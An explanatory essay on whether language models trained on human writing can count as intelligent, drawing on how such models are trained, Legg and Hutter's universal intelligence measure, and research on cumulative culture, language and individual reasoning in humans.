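# Whether a system trained on human writing can count as intelligent: culture, understanding and comparison with people

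## What is being asked, and how text-trained models are made

A language model is a neural network that developers first train to predict the next piece of text, and then train further to answer, reason and act. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini all run on language models. These models get most of their abilities from things people wrote, such as textbooks, arguments, computer code and instructions for mending a bicycle. Philosophers, psychologists and AI researchers disagree about whether a system made this way can count as intelligent. The disagreement is partly about people, because people also get most of what they know from one another. *Culture* here means the knowledge, skills, concepts, norms and tools that people learn from each other rather than inherit in their genes.

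Both people and AI models have attempted the problems of the International Mathematical Olympiad, a yearly contest for students under 20. NDTV reported that 666 contestants sat the paper in Shanghai in July 2026 and seven got full marks. Two Chinese companies, Huawei and Xiaohongshu, announced that their models had also scored 100%, a first for AI according to AFP's *AI catches up with humans to score 100pc at top maths contest* (2026). A year earlier, a model from Google DeepMind (2025) had reached the gold-medal standard. The company said its engineers trained the model by trial and error on problem-solving and theorem-proving data, gave it a curated collection of good solutions, and added some general hints on how to approach olympiad problems. It also said that the contest's own coordinators marked the answers by the criteria they use for students.

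A student prepares in much the same way. She works through old papers and reads other people's solutions, and a coach teaches her tricks that no teenager would invent during an exam. People call her intelligent when she solves the problem, and rarely ask where her methods came from. But if a model solves it with the same methods, many say it has only rearranged what others wrote. What would justify judging the two differently?

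The special coaching does not seem to be the important difference between the system and the student. According to The Decoder, DeepMind researcher Vinay Ramasesh said that a version of the system with no access to olympiad problems or instructions could reach the same gold-medal score. That version had still learned its mathematics from human writing, as every contestant had. The important difference may be that the student needed far less material, that she knows what a triangle is apart from the word, or that she can use the same mind for many other tasks. It is also possible that no difference between them matters. To judge this, one needs to know how a model acquires its abilities and which sense of "intelligent" is meant.

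### How developers make a language model

The longest stage is pre-training. Developers collect a very large body of text and cut it into *tokens*, which are words or fragments of words. The network is in effect an enormous formula with adjustable numbers, called weights. Given a stretch of text, it assigns a probability to every token that might come next. The training program then compares this forecast with the token that the human author actually wrote, and shifts the weights slightly so that the error shrinks. The usual measure of error is

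$$L(\theta) = -\sum_{t} \log p_\theta(x_t \mid x_1, \dots, x_{t-1})$$

where $\theta$ stands for the weights, $x_t$ for the token at position $t$, and $p_\theta$ for the probability that the network gave to that token after all the earlier ones. If the network gave the true next token a probability of 1, the token adds nothing to the sum. At a probability of one half it adds about 0.7, and at one in a thousand about 6.9. Nobody has to label anything, since the text itself contains the right answer at every step.

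*Kimi K2* (Kimi Team, 2025) describes a Chinese model with a trillion weights that was pre-trained on 15.5 trillion tokens, far more than any person reads or hears in a lifetime.

Learning to predict text may give a network more than fluency. Lupyan, Gentry and Zettersten (2025), in *How important is language for human-like intelligence?*, note that a network can learn from word frequencies alone that "morning" often follows "Good". Word frequencies are less help with much other text. A network that must predict the last line of a long multiplication will lower its error if its weights come to carry out something like multiplication, and the same pressure applies to recipes, legal arguments and reports of experiments. Lupyan and colleagues conclude that a large enough network ends up with a compressed model of the world that the text describes. The extent to which this is true is one of the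 main points in dispute. The training objective rewards whatever lowers the error, whether that is a grasp of the subject or a shortcut.

A network fresh from pre-training continues documents. Given a question, it may produce five more questions, because lists of questions are common on the web. So developers train it further on examples of the behaviour they want, such as a question with a good answer or a document with its summary. The method is still next-token prediction, but on a much smaller and more carefully chosen set of texts. *WeAgent-MMSearch* (2026) describes a typical case, the training of a model that searches the web. The developers start from complete, successful demonstrations and count the error only on the tokens that the model must produce, not on what the search tools return. Developers also use human ratings. People compare two answers and pick the better one, a second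 network learns to predict their choices, and the developers adjust the model to give answers that the second network predicts people will prefer.

The next stage is reinforcement learning on tasks whose answers a program can check. The model makes several attempts at a mathematics problem with a known answer, a checker marks each one right or wrong, and the training program makes the steps in the successful attempts more probable. For computer code, the checker runs the program against its tests. If going back over a doubtful step tends to lead to right answers, the model does it more often, even if no demonstration ever included it. Nobody has to write out the solutions from which the model improves, but human writing still matters, because the model must sometimes reach a right answer for there to be anything to reinforce, and its earlier training makes that possible. *Kimi K2* describes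 a model trained with both checkable rewards and its own judgments of its outputs against a list of criteria. The model also practised in real and simulated environments.

The phrase "trained on human text" is only partly true of current models. OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) lists more than 10 trillion tokens of text, more than a billion images, and more than a million hours each of audio and video. It also lists examples of office work that experienced professionals created for training, and synthetic data, which other AI models generated, including three earlier GPT models. Anthropic (2026) also names synthetic data among the sources for its Claude models, which take images as well as text. The Kimi Team (2026) trained Kimi K2.5 on text and images together from the start, in both pre-training and reinforcement learning.

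These sources move the models away from human writing less than the list suggests. People chose to make most photographs and recordings, and OpenAI says its audiovisual material enters through captions, transcripts and related text. Synthetic data come from models that themselves learned from people. The clearest exception is the checker's result in reinforcement learning, because whether a proof holds or a program runs doesn't depend on what anyone has written about it. The published figures are broad ranges, so nobody outside the companies can say how much of a model's ability comes from each source.

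### Three meanings of "intelligent"

In one sense, to be intelligent is to succeed at many different things. The best-known exact version of this idea is in *Universal Intelligence* (2007), where Legg and Hutter wanted a measure that would apply to a dog, a person or a chess computer. They collected psychologists' definitions of intelligence and found a common core: "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". An environment here is anything the agent can act on and get a response from. In one of their examples, a player guesses how many of two tossed coins will land heads, and keeps the coins if the guess is right. Guessing one every time is the best policy if the coins are fair, but a capable agent will notice if they are biased and switch when another guess is better.

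Their formula adds up an agent's success over all such environments:

$$\Upsilon(\pi) = \sum_{\mu \in E} 2^{-K(\mu)}\, V_\mu^\pi$$

- $\pi$ is the agent, treated as a rule that gives the probability of each possible next action, in view of everything that has happened so far.
- $\mu$ is one environment, a rule that gives the probability of each next observation and reward. The reward is a number that tells the agent how well it is doing.
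- $E$ is the set of all environments that a computer could simulate and whose rewards never add up to more than 1.
- $V_\mu^\pi$ is the total reward that agent $\pi$ can expect to collect in environment $\mu$.
- $K(\mu)$ is the environment's Kolmogorov complexity: the length, in bits, of the shortest computer program that describes it.
- $2^{-K(\mu)}$ is the weight of that environment in the total. Each extra bit of description halves it, so an environment that takes 10 bits to describe counts for about a thousandth, and one that takes 20 bits for about a millionth.
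- $\Upsilon(\pi)$, the Greek letter upsilon, is the agent's universal intelligence.

The weights express Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits. A sensible person would continue 2, 4, 6, 8 with 10, although a more complicated polynomial fits the same four numbers and gives 58. Legg and Hutter want agents to benefit, on average, from preferring simpler explanations. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) welcomes the link between intelligence and good decisions across many environments but rejects using Occam's razor to justify the weighting.

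The formula rewards good performance across many environments. Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer, does extremely well in one environment that carries very little weight, and badly in nearly all others. Legg and Hutter therefore rank it below a crude program that only keeps a table of which actions have led to rewards. By the same reasoning, a perfect olympiad paper is very weak evidence of intelligence by itself, whether a person or a machine wrote it.

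No program can compute $K$ in general, so nobody can work out $\Upsilon$ for a model or a person, and Legg and Hutter call their proposal a definition rather than a test. Legg and Veness (2011), in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, tried to make it usable and conceded that this was not straightforward. Legg and Hutter suspect that the human score might not be very high compared with some learning algorithms, because so much of the brain serves the particular senses people have. These gaps leave the definition open to opposite readings. Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus, in *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, cite it as centred on robustness and generality, and use it against writers who infer general intelligence from high test scores.

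The formula also ignores what goes on inside the agent. Two agents that respond alike in every situation get the same score, even if one reasons and the other looks up its replies in an impossibly large table. Legg and Hutter openly accept this. So learning from human writing does not lower a model's score on their measure, as long as the model can use what it learned. They ask whether a library, which holds a great deal of knowledge, is intelligent, and answer that knowledge is not enough unless something can use it effectively.

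The word can also refer to the ability to learn, as when a teacher calls a child bright who knows very little yet. Legg and Hutter lean this way in their prose, though not in their formula. They write that solving a hard problem at once is a matter of experience, and that intelligence shows in how quickly one adapts. Psychologists draw a similar line between *crystallised* intelligence, a person's accumulated knowledge and abilities, and *fluid* intelligence, the general capacity to deal with new problems. An ordinary test can underrate someone who learns fast but has had little schooling. *What General Intelligence Requires* (Bakshi, 2026) recounts that the AI researcher François Chollet proposed measuring how efficiently a system acquires new skills. Current models do well by this measure in at least one setting. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports a score of 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark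 of unfamiliar environments, where the model used its actions more efficiently than the human baseline on 96% of levels. That result describes how a model copes with something new after it has been trained. If one also counts the trillions of tokens used to train it, the olympiad student looks like a much more efficient learner.

Finally, people call someone intelligent when she understands what she is saying. A student who has memorised a proof in a language she cannot read may write it out perfectly and understand none of it. Critics suspect that a model is in a similar position because its words may lack *grounding*, whatever connects a symbol to the thing in the world that it is about. Quattrociocchi and colleagues add that similar answers can come from very different processes. In one comparison they describe, models' ratings of the reliability of news sources often matched people's,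 but the models used different criteria and gave confident ratings where people withheld judgment for lack of evidence. Legg and Hutter reply that if understanding affects what an agent can do, their measure already includes it, and if it does not, they do not see how one would even define it. The news example fits the first half of that reply rather well, because the difference in process affected the models' answers when evidence was lacking.

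Intelligence in any of these senses is different from consciousness, which is whether there is anything it is like to be the system, and from moral status, which is whether its interests count for their own sake. A machine might pass every test of problem-solving without feeling anything, and a newborn baby has moral status even though it would fail them all.

### Four positions

The culture-as-intelligence view holds that intelligence lies largely in accumulated culture, so a person or model that acquires that culture in usable form shares in that intelligence. Those who see models as a *cultural technology* regard them as tools like writing, print and the library catalogue, which change how people store, pass on and reorganise what they know, while the intelligence remains with the people. Defenders of grounding hold that understanding needs some contact with the world, which text alone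 cannot supply. On the performance view, a system is intelligent if it does what intelligent people do over a wide enough range of tasks, whatever it is made of and wherever it got its methods.

These four views overlap. Lupyan and colleagues, who come close to the culture-as-intelligence view, also rely heavily on what models can do. A person could think that today's models are tools but that a robot with the same training would be something more. The culture-as-intelligence view, however, rests on the claim that people owe most of their intelligence to what other people have already worked out, and one can examine that claim without studying machines.

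## How much of human intelligence comes from culture

*What Makes Us Smart?* (Henrich and Muthukrishna, 2023) makes the fullest case that people owe their intelligence mainly to one another. Henrich and Muthukrishna, who study how culture evolves, reject what they call the "myth of the heroic brain", the belief that humans are clever because each person has a powerful problem-solving organ. As an example of this belief, they quote the psychologist Steven Pinker, who wrote that innovation happens when "some person knuckles down, racks his brain, musters his ingenuity". They give two reasons to doubt it. First, psychologists have spent decades documenting how poorly individuals reason: people rely on small, biased samples, look for whatever confirms their beliefs and overrate their own understanding. Second, several people have often made the same invention independently, as happened with calculus,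 the telephone and natural selection. This would be a strange coincidence if each invention needed a rare genius, but less strange if the necessary ideas were already circulating and somebody was going to combine them sooner or later.

Their own explanation is *cumulative culture*, which grows over generations because each generation keeps and improves what it received, until no individual could reinvent it. As Stewart-Williams, in *How Culture Makes Us Smarter*, points out, nobody could design even a kayak from scratch. Henrich and Muthukrishna use the name *collective brain* for a population whose linked members store knowledge and innovate together, and they make four claims about it:

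1. A population innovates faster if it is larger, well connected and more varied in the way its members think.
2. Individuals solve problems better if they can draw on more of what the collective brain has produced.
3. Once there is too much knowledge for one head, people specialise, and a group's success depends on how differently its members think and how well they listen to each other.
4. Whether a group decides wisely depends on the norms it has inherited. The Canadian Supreme Court, for example, had its lowest-ranking judges speak first, so that senior colleagues could not sway them.

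The claim about innovation relies heavily on American patents. In 1924 the United States restricted immigration from eastern and southern Europe. Patenting then fell by two-thirds across 36 fields to which eastern Europeans had contributed, and native-born Americans patented 62% less. Too much connection can also be a problem, because a highly connected population may settle on a mediocre solution before a better one has had time to mature. For example, electric cars made up over a third of the cars produced in the United States in 1900, but they almost vanished after Ford's Model T beat them on price and range.

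The claim about individuals matters more for deciding what intelligence is. Many societies traditionally counted "1, 2, 3, many", and others counted along parts of the body up to a fixed limit such as 12 or 28. A schoolchild who knows fractions and algebra can solve problems that the cleverest people in those societies could not have solved. Schooling also raises IQ. Scores in rural American towns rose steeply in the early twentieth century, when schools, roads and railways reached the towns. Some of the largest gains of the past hundred years came on tests that psychologists had thought were unaffected by culture, such as the pattern puzzles in Raven's Matrices.

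Part of this follows from how Henrich and Muthukrishna define "smarter". They mean better at solving the problems that one's own society poses, so whatever a society usefully teaches will make its members smarter almost automatically. By the same definition, schooling can make people less smart in some places, because children in small-scale societies who go to school often become worse at finding their way through forest. The gains on Raven's Matrices are better evidence, since those puzzles require reasoning about unfamiliar patterns, although school may partly train people for such puzzles.

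### Skills that people do not fully understand

Henrich's best-known examples are about survival. In the interview *Joseph Henrich — Humans defeated smarter species with cultural evolution*, Patel recalls the stranded European explorers in Henrich's book *The Secret of Our Success*, who starved in places where foragers had lived for thousands of years. Their brains were as good as the foragers' and their equipment was modern for its time, but they did not know how to hunt the local animals or make the local plants safe to eat. These stories are a selection, and a stranded crew may also be ill or badly led, but they do show that general cleverness helps little when people have only a few weeks to learn.

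Bitter cassava, a root that South Americans learned to eat, contains cyanide. A cook who rinses it a little removes some of the bad taste and may feel no immediate harm, but the poison builds up over time. South American populations developed a long procedure that makes the root safe. An individual could hardly discover the later steps by trial and error, because the food already seems fine without them and the illness comes too late for anyone to connect it to the food. Henrich told Patel how the procedure could have evolved without anyone knowing about cyanide. Households that processed the root more thoroughly were healthier and had more children, and their neighbours copied many of these successful families' habits, including their recipes. This is a reconstruction, since no one observed it happening, but later history fits it. When the plant reached Africa, people there ate it without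 processing it properly and fell ill.

Jacob Harris, Robert Boyd and Brian Wood looked for this kind of partial knowledge in living craftsmen. The Hadza of Tanzania get most of their meat with bows they make themselves, and boys begin making them at about three. According to ASU News' *Researchers take aim at the evolution of traditional technologies* (2021), Harris and Wood interviewed 64 skilled bow makers, aged 15 to 77, in five camps. They asked each man how a small change, such as a stronger pull or a wider gap between the string and the inside of the bow, would affect the arrow's speed or the bow's noise. The researchers compared the answers with what engineers know about bows. The men understood some trade-offs and missed others. Older makers knew no more than younger ones, no individual stood out as an expert on how bows work, and some features of the design seemed to follow custom.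 Henrich adds that the makers could say little about other kinds of wood, which they had never tried, and did not understand how the wood compresses.

Interviews can only test what people can put into words, and a craftsman may know how to do more than he can explain. The makers also understood a fair amount. Harris therefore does not take the result to show that culture matters more than reasoning, and thinks a good theory would have to include both.

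### Small children and apes

A chimpanzee that grew up beside Hadza hunters would not learn to make bows, so people must bring something to culture that other apes lack. One possibility is that humans think better in every domain. Another is that small children are no better than apes at dealing with objects but much better at dealing with people, and learn the rest from other people.

Herrmann and colleagues tested these possibilities in 2007. According to *cultural intelligence hypothesis*, a set of online notes on the study, they gave the same tasks to 106 chimpanzees, 32 orangutans and 105 children aged two and a half. On the physical tasks, which concerned space, quantity and cause, the children and the chimpanzees both got 68% right. The social tasks concerned communication, learning from others and *theory of mind*, the ability to work out what someone else wants or believes. On these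 the children did more than twice as well as the apes, as Scientific American's *Human Toddlers Trump Apes on Social Skills* reported. In one task, the children watched the experimenter get food out of a tube and did the same, whereas the apes mostly bit and scratched the tube.

Scores on some individual tasks, from the same notes' page on the 2007 paper, show how uneven the profile is:

| Task | Children | Chimpanzees |
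|---|---|---|
| Theory of mind | 65% | 40% |
| Adding quantities | 64% | 69% |
| Following a hidden object as it moves (transposition) | 57% | 70% |
| Using a tool | 23% | 74% |

Herrmann said that the results contradict the hypothesis of a general human advantage and support the idea that humans have special skills for social learning. The results do so for children aged two and a half, but they cannot rule out that human reasoning about objects gains an advantage later, for biological reasons, as the brain matures. The experimenters were human, which may have helped the children on the social tasks, and the children had already spent more than two years among talking adults. But if the human advantage starts with learning from others, that ability is itself a kind of intelligence and is not wholly a product of culture.

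### How many people it takes to keep a skill

If people copy skills that they only partly understand, they will make mistakes, and a skill could decay. Henrich (2004), in *Demography and Cultural Evolution*, worked out when this should happen. In his model everyone tries to copy the most skilled person of the previous generation. Most copies turn out worse than the original, but a few turn out better through luck or experiment. From one generation to the next, average skill changes by

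$$\Delta \bar z = -\alpha + \beta(\varepsilon + \ln N)$$

- $\bar z$ is the average level of the skill, for example how straight people can make an arrow shaft, and $\Delta \bar z$ is its change.
- $\alpha$ is how far the most common result of copying falls short of the original. It is large for skills that are hard to learn.
- $\beta$ is how widely the copies differ from one another.
- $N$ is the number of people who learn from each other, and $\ln N$ is its natural logarithm.
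- $\varepsilon$ is Euler's constant, about 0.577. It enters because Henrich describes the results of copying with a Gumbel distribution, a lopsided bell curve with a long tail on the side of high skill.

The most common copy lies $\alpha$ below the original. The long tail puts the average copy $\beta\varepsilon$ above that, and the best of $N$ copies is, on average over many generations, a further $\beta \ln N$ higher. The next generation imitates the best copy, so skill grows if that copy is better than the original and decays if it is not. *Group Selection as a Safeguard Against AI Substitution* (Zhong, Eisenmann and colleagues, 2026) gives everyday examples of the two parameters. Advanced mathematics is hard to learn and beginners tend to make the same mistakes, so $\alpha$ is high and $\beta$ is low. Creative writing is also hard to copy, but attempts vary widely, so both are high.

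Setting the change to zero gives the population below which people lose the skill:

$$N^* = e^{\alpha/\beta - \varepsilon}$$

Suppose a difficult skill has $\alpha = 8$ and $\beta = 1$. The threshold population is then $N^* = e^{7.42}$, or about 1,670 people. If 5,000 people learn from each other, average skill rises by 1.09 per generation, but if only 800 do, it falls by 0.74. An easier skill with $\alpha = 5$ and the same $\beta$ has a threshold of about 83 people, so it keeps improving in both populations. If copies of the difficult skill varied a little more, with $\beta = 1.2$, its threshold would drop to about 440 people, because more of the deviations would be improvements.

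Henrich used the model to explain the history of Tasmania, which rising seas cut off from Australia between 12,000 and 10,000 years ago. By his account, Tasmanians had about 24 kinds of tool when Europeans arrived, while Aboriginal Australians across the strait had nearly all of these and hundreds more. Bone tools disappear from the Tasmanian record about 3,500 years ago, although stone tools improved slightly. The model allows for both, since simple skills can survive in populations too small to maintain difficult ones. Henrich estimates that there were about 800 learners, based on an estimated 4,000 inhabitants minus children, older people and whichever sex did not practise a given craft. He doubts that the climate made complex tools useless, because people in Tierra del Fuego, which is colder, had bows, nets and barbed spears. Those people also had contact with larger groups to the north.

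In *Population size does not explain past changes in cultural complexity*, Vaesen, Collard and colleagues (2016) dispute the history as well as the model. They write that bone points are the only type of artefact Tasmanians are known to have stopped making, and that these were easy to make by breaking a long bone and rubbing the end on something rough. Later Tasmanians wove baskets, built seaworthy bark canoes and knew a large repertoire of songs and dances, all of which are harder to learn. If they are right, Tasmanians lost an easy skill while still practising harder ones, but Henrich's explanation predicts the loss of hard skills.

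Vaesen and colleagues also object that children in small societies learn mainly from their parents, and that population size makes no difference in a model where everyone learns only that way. Henrich had already considered learners who copy the most skilled person a fraction $p$ of the time and their parents otherwise. His formula then gives the same change multiplied by $p$, so skills grow or decay more slowly but the threshold stays the same. The objection works only if $p$ is zero. In *Understanding cumulative cultural evolution*, Henrich, Boyd and colleagues reply that learners commonly start with their parents and later turn to someone more skilled, as Aka foragers in central Africa do when they learn from great hunters. They left the Tasmanian evidence to a separate paper.

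Comparisons of living and recorded societies have given Henrich less support. Vaesen and colleagues found eight studies that tested population size alongside at least one other possible cause of complex technology. Six found no effect of population size, and four of those found a link only with how risky the environment was. The other two studied people who produce their own food. In *Population Size and Cultural Evolution in Nonindustrial Food-Producing Societies* (2013), Collard, Ruttle and colleagues examined 40 farming and herding groups and found that larger groups had more tools and more complex tools. This may have another explanation, since larger societies tend to have specialists, who can spend more time on one craft.

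Henrich and colleagues reply that a census is the wrong measure, because the model concerns how many people share information, and hunter-gatherers may exchange know-how with many neighbouring groups. This is a fair reading of the formula, but it means that the failed tests neither refute nor support the model. The link with population size remains unproven for hunter-gatherers until someone measures who learns from whom across many societies. *Modelling effects of inter-group contact* also describes the findings as conflicting, and mentions the suggestion that population size is a better predictor among food producers.

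Laboratory experiments support the mechanism. Henrich and Muthukrishna describe one in which successive generations of participants learned to tie climbing knots or to reproduce a picture with editing software. Some participants could learn from more members of the previous generation than others could. Both conditions had gifted people, but only the better-connected groups improved on the best work of their predecessors. In the last generation, their worst performer did better than the best performer in the other condition. The experiment shows that access to more teachers can outweigh individual talent, but it cannot show that this is what happened in Tasmania.

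### Language

People pass on much of their culture in words, and the words themselves are part of that culture. Lupyan and colleagues give the example of a system of number words, which very few people could invent but children learn easily with the rest of their language. People without number words struggle to represent exact quantities, even if they live among people who count. On this view, a vocabulary contains distinctions that other people have already found, and a child picks them up with little effort by learning the language.

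Researchers cannot ethically deprive a child of language, but some deaf children grow up without any conventional sign language. Lupyan and colleagues cite studies in which such children had difficulty with spatial reasoning and theory of mind, the understanding of other people's minds. They also cite research on adults with aphasia, the loss of language through a stroke or other brain damage. These adults do worse on some nonverbal reasoning tests and may have trouble seeing that cherries and bricks are similar in colour, but their theory of mind is largely intact. Lupyan and colleagues suggest that language matters for developing theory of mind, since children learn what people think mostly by being told, and that adults can keep this understanding without language.

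These cases are hard to interpret because a deaf child without sign language also misses conversation, stories and much of school, and a stroke may damage nearby brain tissue not involved in language. Experiments on healthy adults avoid both problems, though they use only small tasks. People learn a new category more easily when it has a name, and they have more trouble learning a rule when the experimenter interferes with their use of language.

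Fedorenko, Piantadosi and Gibson (2024) argue instead that language is a tool for communication and that thought does not depend on it. Their evidence, as Lupyan and colleagues summarise it, comes from brain imaging, which shows that a network of frontal and temporal areas becomes active when people hear or read sentences, but not when they work with numbers, interpret actions or think about other people's minds. Lupyan and colleagues reply that skills become specialised in the brain with practice, and that a specialised system can still affect others. For example, hearing the right word can help people see an object that would otherwise be invisible to them, even though vision is not a linguistic process.

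Both sides may be right about different things. The imaging results suggest that adults can do a good deal of thinking while the language network is quiet, but they provide much less evidence about how people acquire the concepts they think with. The dispute also matters less for the role of culture than one might expect. Even if language is only for communication, people use it to pass on number systems, recipes and proofs, and a person who never had language would have to do without most of these.

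### The case for individual reasoning

The main rival to Henrich's account is the *cognitive niche* hypothesis, which Pinker and others defend. It holds that people succeed because they work out how things behave, which lets them invent and refine tools within a lifetime and adapt quickly if their surroundings change. On this account, people need to understand cause and effect both to improve a technique and to pass it on, so learning a craft depends more on understanding why the steps work than on copying them on faith.

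Some experiments support this view. *Cognitive requirements of cumulative culture* reports that people with no experience of basket-making could plan and build baskets, and that those who worked alone improved their designs over several attempts, which suggests that they reasoned about causes. Someone who finds a discarded tool beside the remains of a meal might work out in the same way what it was for and how to make another. In *Causal Cognition, Force Dynamics and Early Hunting Technologies*, Gärdenfors and Lombard (2018) distinguish seven grades of causal thinking and examine which of them hunters needed for weapons ranging from the stabbing spear to the poisoned arrow. They conclude that technology and causal reasoning influenced each other as they developed.

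The workings of a basket, though, are visible, so anyone can see a hole in it and test a repair on the spot. *Cognitive requirements of cumulative culture* concedes that reverse engineering becomes implausible when a technology's workings are hidden, and the poison in cassava is very hard to detect. So the two accounts may each be right about different technologies, with the Hadza bow somewhere in between.

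Henrich's model also relies on more individual intelligence than his attack on heroic brains suggests. His learners have to recognise who is most skilled, and some of the improvements they pass on come from deliberate experiments. He assumes that evolved mental abilities are the same in all human populations, so the model can address why one human group has more complex tools than another, but not why chimpanzees have no bows.

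Biology cannot explain most of the abilities people have gained in recent millennia. Henrich and Muthukrishna note that the human brain probably stopped growing some 200,000 years ago and appears to have shrunk over the last 20,000, a period in which people went from hunting and gathering to algebra and spacecraft. Almost all of that increase in ability must come from culture. Culture also accounts for part of people's ability to solve the abstract puzzles in IQ tests. But it is not all of intelligence. Stewart-Williams remembers a film of an orangutan paddling a canoe, which it could never have invented, and remarks that people are in the same position with nearly everything they use. A human child, however, will go on to learn how to build the canoe, and may one day improve it. No one can say what percentage of her intelligence is cultural, because she needs both the culture she inherits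 and the ability to learn from it. Culture deserves most of the credit if "intelligent" means able to do many things, but the child deserves much of it if the word means quick to learn.

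## The case that people and models share the same cultural intelligence

A child at school and a language model in training take in many of the same things, such as number words, proofs, recipes and legal arguments. If people owe most of their abilities to this material, a model may owe its abilities to it too. Lupyan and colleagues end their article by saying that the intelligence of language models depends on the mental work of countless people, and "So too does our own intelligence."

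Lupyan and colleagues argue that vocabulary makes learning easier for a network, as it does for a child, because earlier speakers have already sorted the world into useful distinctions. On their account, a strong enough network can recover a compressed model of that world from the words. As evidence, they point to abilities that networks gain through training. One is systematicity, which lets anyone who understands "Mary loves John" also understand "John loves Mary". Another is working out what a speaker means beyond the literal words. Researchers had considered these abilities necessary for learning a language, but networks seem to pick them up from language itself.

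Perhaps any rich source of data would work as well as language. Lupyan and colleagues say the direct test would be to compare networks trained on language with networks trained on everything else. They predict that networks without language would struggle with analogies and with understanding other minds. Rothschild (2024), in *Language and Thought*, suggests that language might be special because it leaves so much out. The sentence "your bicycle has been stolen" takes up about 200 bits on a computer, while a 15-second video of the theft takes up about 12 million. The video also shows the thief's coat and the passing traffic, and a system that tries to predict the next frame has to deal with all of it. Rothschild claims that only AI systems with extensive language training reason well across many subjects. One result that would refute him, he says, is a system without language training that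 learned new video games as fast as people do. GPT-6 Astra's success in unfamiliar environments does not refute him, because that model learned from trillions of words.

In *Agentic AI and the next intelligence explosion*, Evans, Bratton and Agüera y Arcas (2026) describe human intelligence as "already a collective property, not an individual one". In their account, language created the "cultural ratchet", the psychologist Michael Tomasello's name for the way culture accumulates. Writing, law and bureaucracy then let people coordinate work over longer periods than any participant could. Their example is a Sumerian scribe who kept grain accounts without understanding what the accounts did for the economy. In their opinion, the accounting system was more intelligent than the scribe. They regard language models as the latest step in this long series, the cultural ratchet "made computationally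 active".

Blaise Agüera y Arcas, who founded the Google research team that all three belong to, put the point about people more bluntly when he told a Harvard audience that "human individuals are not very smart" (Harvard Gazette, *Artificial intelligence may not be artificial*, 2025). He said that no individual could transplant an organ or fly to the moon, and that people do these things by specialising and working together. In *AI Is Evolving — And Changing Our Understanding Of Intelligence*, Agüera y Arcas and Manyika conclude that a model trained on the output of many people will have a breadth that no single person has. Hargadon (2026), a blogger, considers "intelligence" the perfect word for what models have achieved, because people also acquire theirs mainly from language and the surrounding culture.

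The most extreme statements come from blogs and forums. In *Language Models as Cognitive Cultures*, dhealy writes that "the data corpus is synonymous with the intelligence", but later softens this to "mostly true". *Limits to Learning*, a forum essay that draws on Henrich, argues that intelligence consists of memes, the ideas and habits that people copy from one another. It calls the difference in individual intelligence between humans and chimpanzees "small to none", and suggests that a cat's brain could probably be as good a language model as GPT-4 if someone could set the strengths of its connections directly. On this account, Einstein was the person in whom Maxwell's equations, Riemann's geometry and a few other ideas happened to combine first.

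### Three versions of the view

These writers do not all mean the same thing. Suppose a girl learns long division at school and can now divide 7,613 by 23 on paper. On the causal version of the view, the lessons gave her an ability that now belongs to her, much as exercise gives muscles strength. On the component version, the procedure she learned is a working part of her ability. If she forgot it, she could no longer do the division, although her brain would be as good as before. On the location version, the intelligence lies in the mathematical tradition, and the girl only carries a piece of it.

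The causal version implies the least about models, since the same lessons may affect learners differently. On the component version, a model that can do long division has one of the parts that make the girl capable, but it may lack others. On the location version, the girl and the model carry the same intelligence, so there is little left to dispute.

Rothschild commits only to the causal version and leaves open how much of human ability comes from language. Lupyan and colleagues are closer to the component version, because they think words help build the internal models that people think with. The two internet essays defend the location version. Evans and colleagues also defend it, but they locate intelligence in the interaction between people rather than in a collection of texts.

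### The argument and its weak points

None of these writers sets out a formal argument, but together they rely on four premises:

1. Most of a person's power to solve problems comes from cultural tools that she has learned, such as number systems, concepts and methods.
2. Text records those tools.
3. A network that learns to predict text acquires the tools in a form it can use.
4. Whoever has the tools in usable form has the intelligence that they confer.

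If all four are true, models have most of the kind of intelligence that people have.

Tenenbaum (2026), in *Language Is Not All You Need*, gives the best reason to doubt that intelligence starts with culture. Tenenbaum, a cognitive scientist at MIT, argues that it starts with a brain built to model the world and choose actions in it. Children make reasonable inferences about the world and about other people's goals before they can talk. Mice learn to move about and handle objects without language, and with brains about a thousand times smaller than ours. He thinks reading and writing greatly speed up a kind of thinking that has already begun.

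Defenders can rightly reply that the human brain has hardly changed since people lived by hunting and gathering, so culture must explain what people have gained since then. But this explains differences between people. A field's area depends on its length and its width, and nobody can say what share of the area is due to the length, but if two fields are equally wide, any difference in area must come from the length. People of different centuries have similar brains and different cultures, like fields of equal width and different lengths. A person and a network differ in both respects, so the historical evidence cannot show that the same culture will make them equally capable.

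*Limits to Learning* concedes that evolution adapted human brains to absorb culture quickly. This fits badly with its claim about chimpanzees, since a talent for absorbing culture is a difference between individuals. The concession weakens the comparison with models less, because engineers also had to design a network that could learn from text. Both people and models therefore combine a culture with a learner, though it remains an open question whether the two learners get the same things from culture.

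**What text leaves out.** Much know-how has never been written down. The Hadza bow makers could not explain some features of their own bows, and a baker can tell by touch when dough is ready but would have trouble describing the feeling. An apprentice learns such things by working beside someone who can do them. The written record is also selective. dhealy points out that rulers commissioned poems and had their laws copied, people copied popular plays many times, and wars and fires destroyed other works. He adds that the internet is disproportionately in English.

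People put more into writing than they intend to. *The dynamics of cultural systems* (Jansson, 2026) describes culture as a web of linked beliefs, practices and objects. In the United States, for example, certain political opinions tend to go together with certain lifestyles, including the choice of coffee. A model can learn these links without anyone listing them, because they appear throughout people's writing. Jansson thinks language models succeed partly because they capture these links.

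This reply works for manners, opinions and concepts, but not for physical knowledge such as the feel of dough. Developers now also train models on video, but video shows a baker's hands and not what the baker feels. The premise is therefore strongest for mathematics, law and programming, which people learn largely from written material, so a model could share most of their cultural tools. It is weakest for crafts such as bow making, where a model could share few of them.

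In *Is There Anything “Artificial” About Artificial Intelligence?*, Crockett (2025) asked Agüera y Arcas whether language models are just statistics. Agüera y Arcas answered that compressing the statistics of something "forces understanding", and used multiplication as his example. A learner can memorise the products of all 100 pairs of one-digit numbers, but there are 810,000 pairs of three-digit numbers, and each further digit multiplies the count by about a hundred. A network with limited capacity will do better if it stores a method of multiplying, which also works for pairs it has never seen.

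The example shows why a network would benefit from learning the method, but not that the network will learn it in training. It might instead learn several shortcuts that each work for some numbers. Tenenbaum thinks language models' uneven results show this kind of weakness. In December 2025, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 got a perfect score on the AIME, a very hard mathematics contest for American high-school students. The same model got less than 75% on a contest for third and fourth graders.

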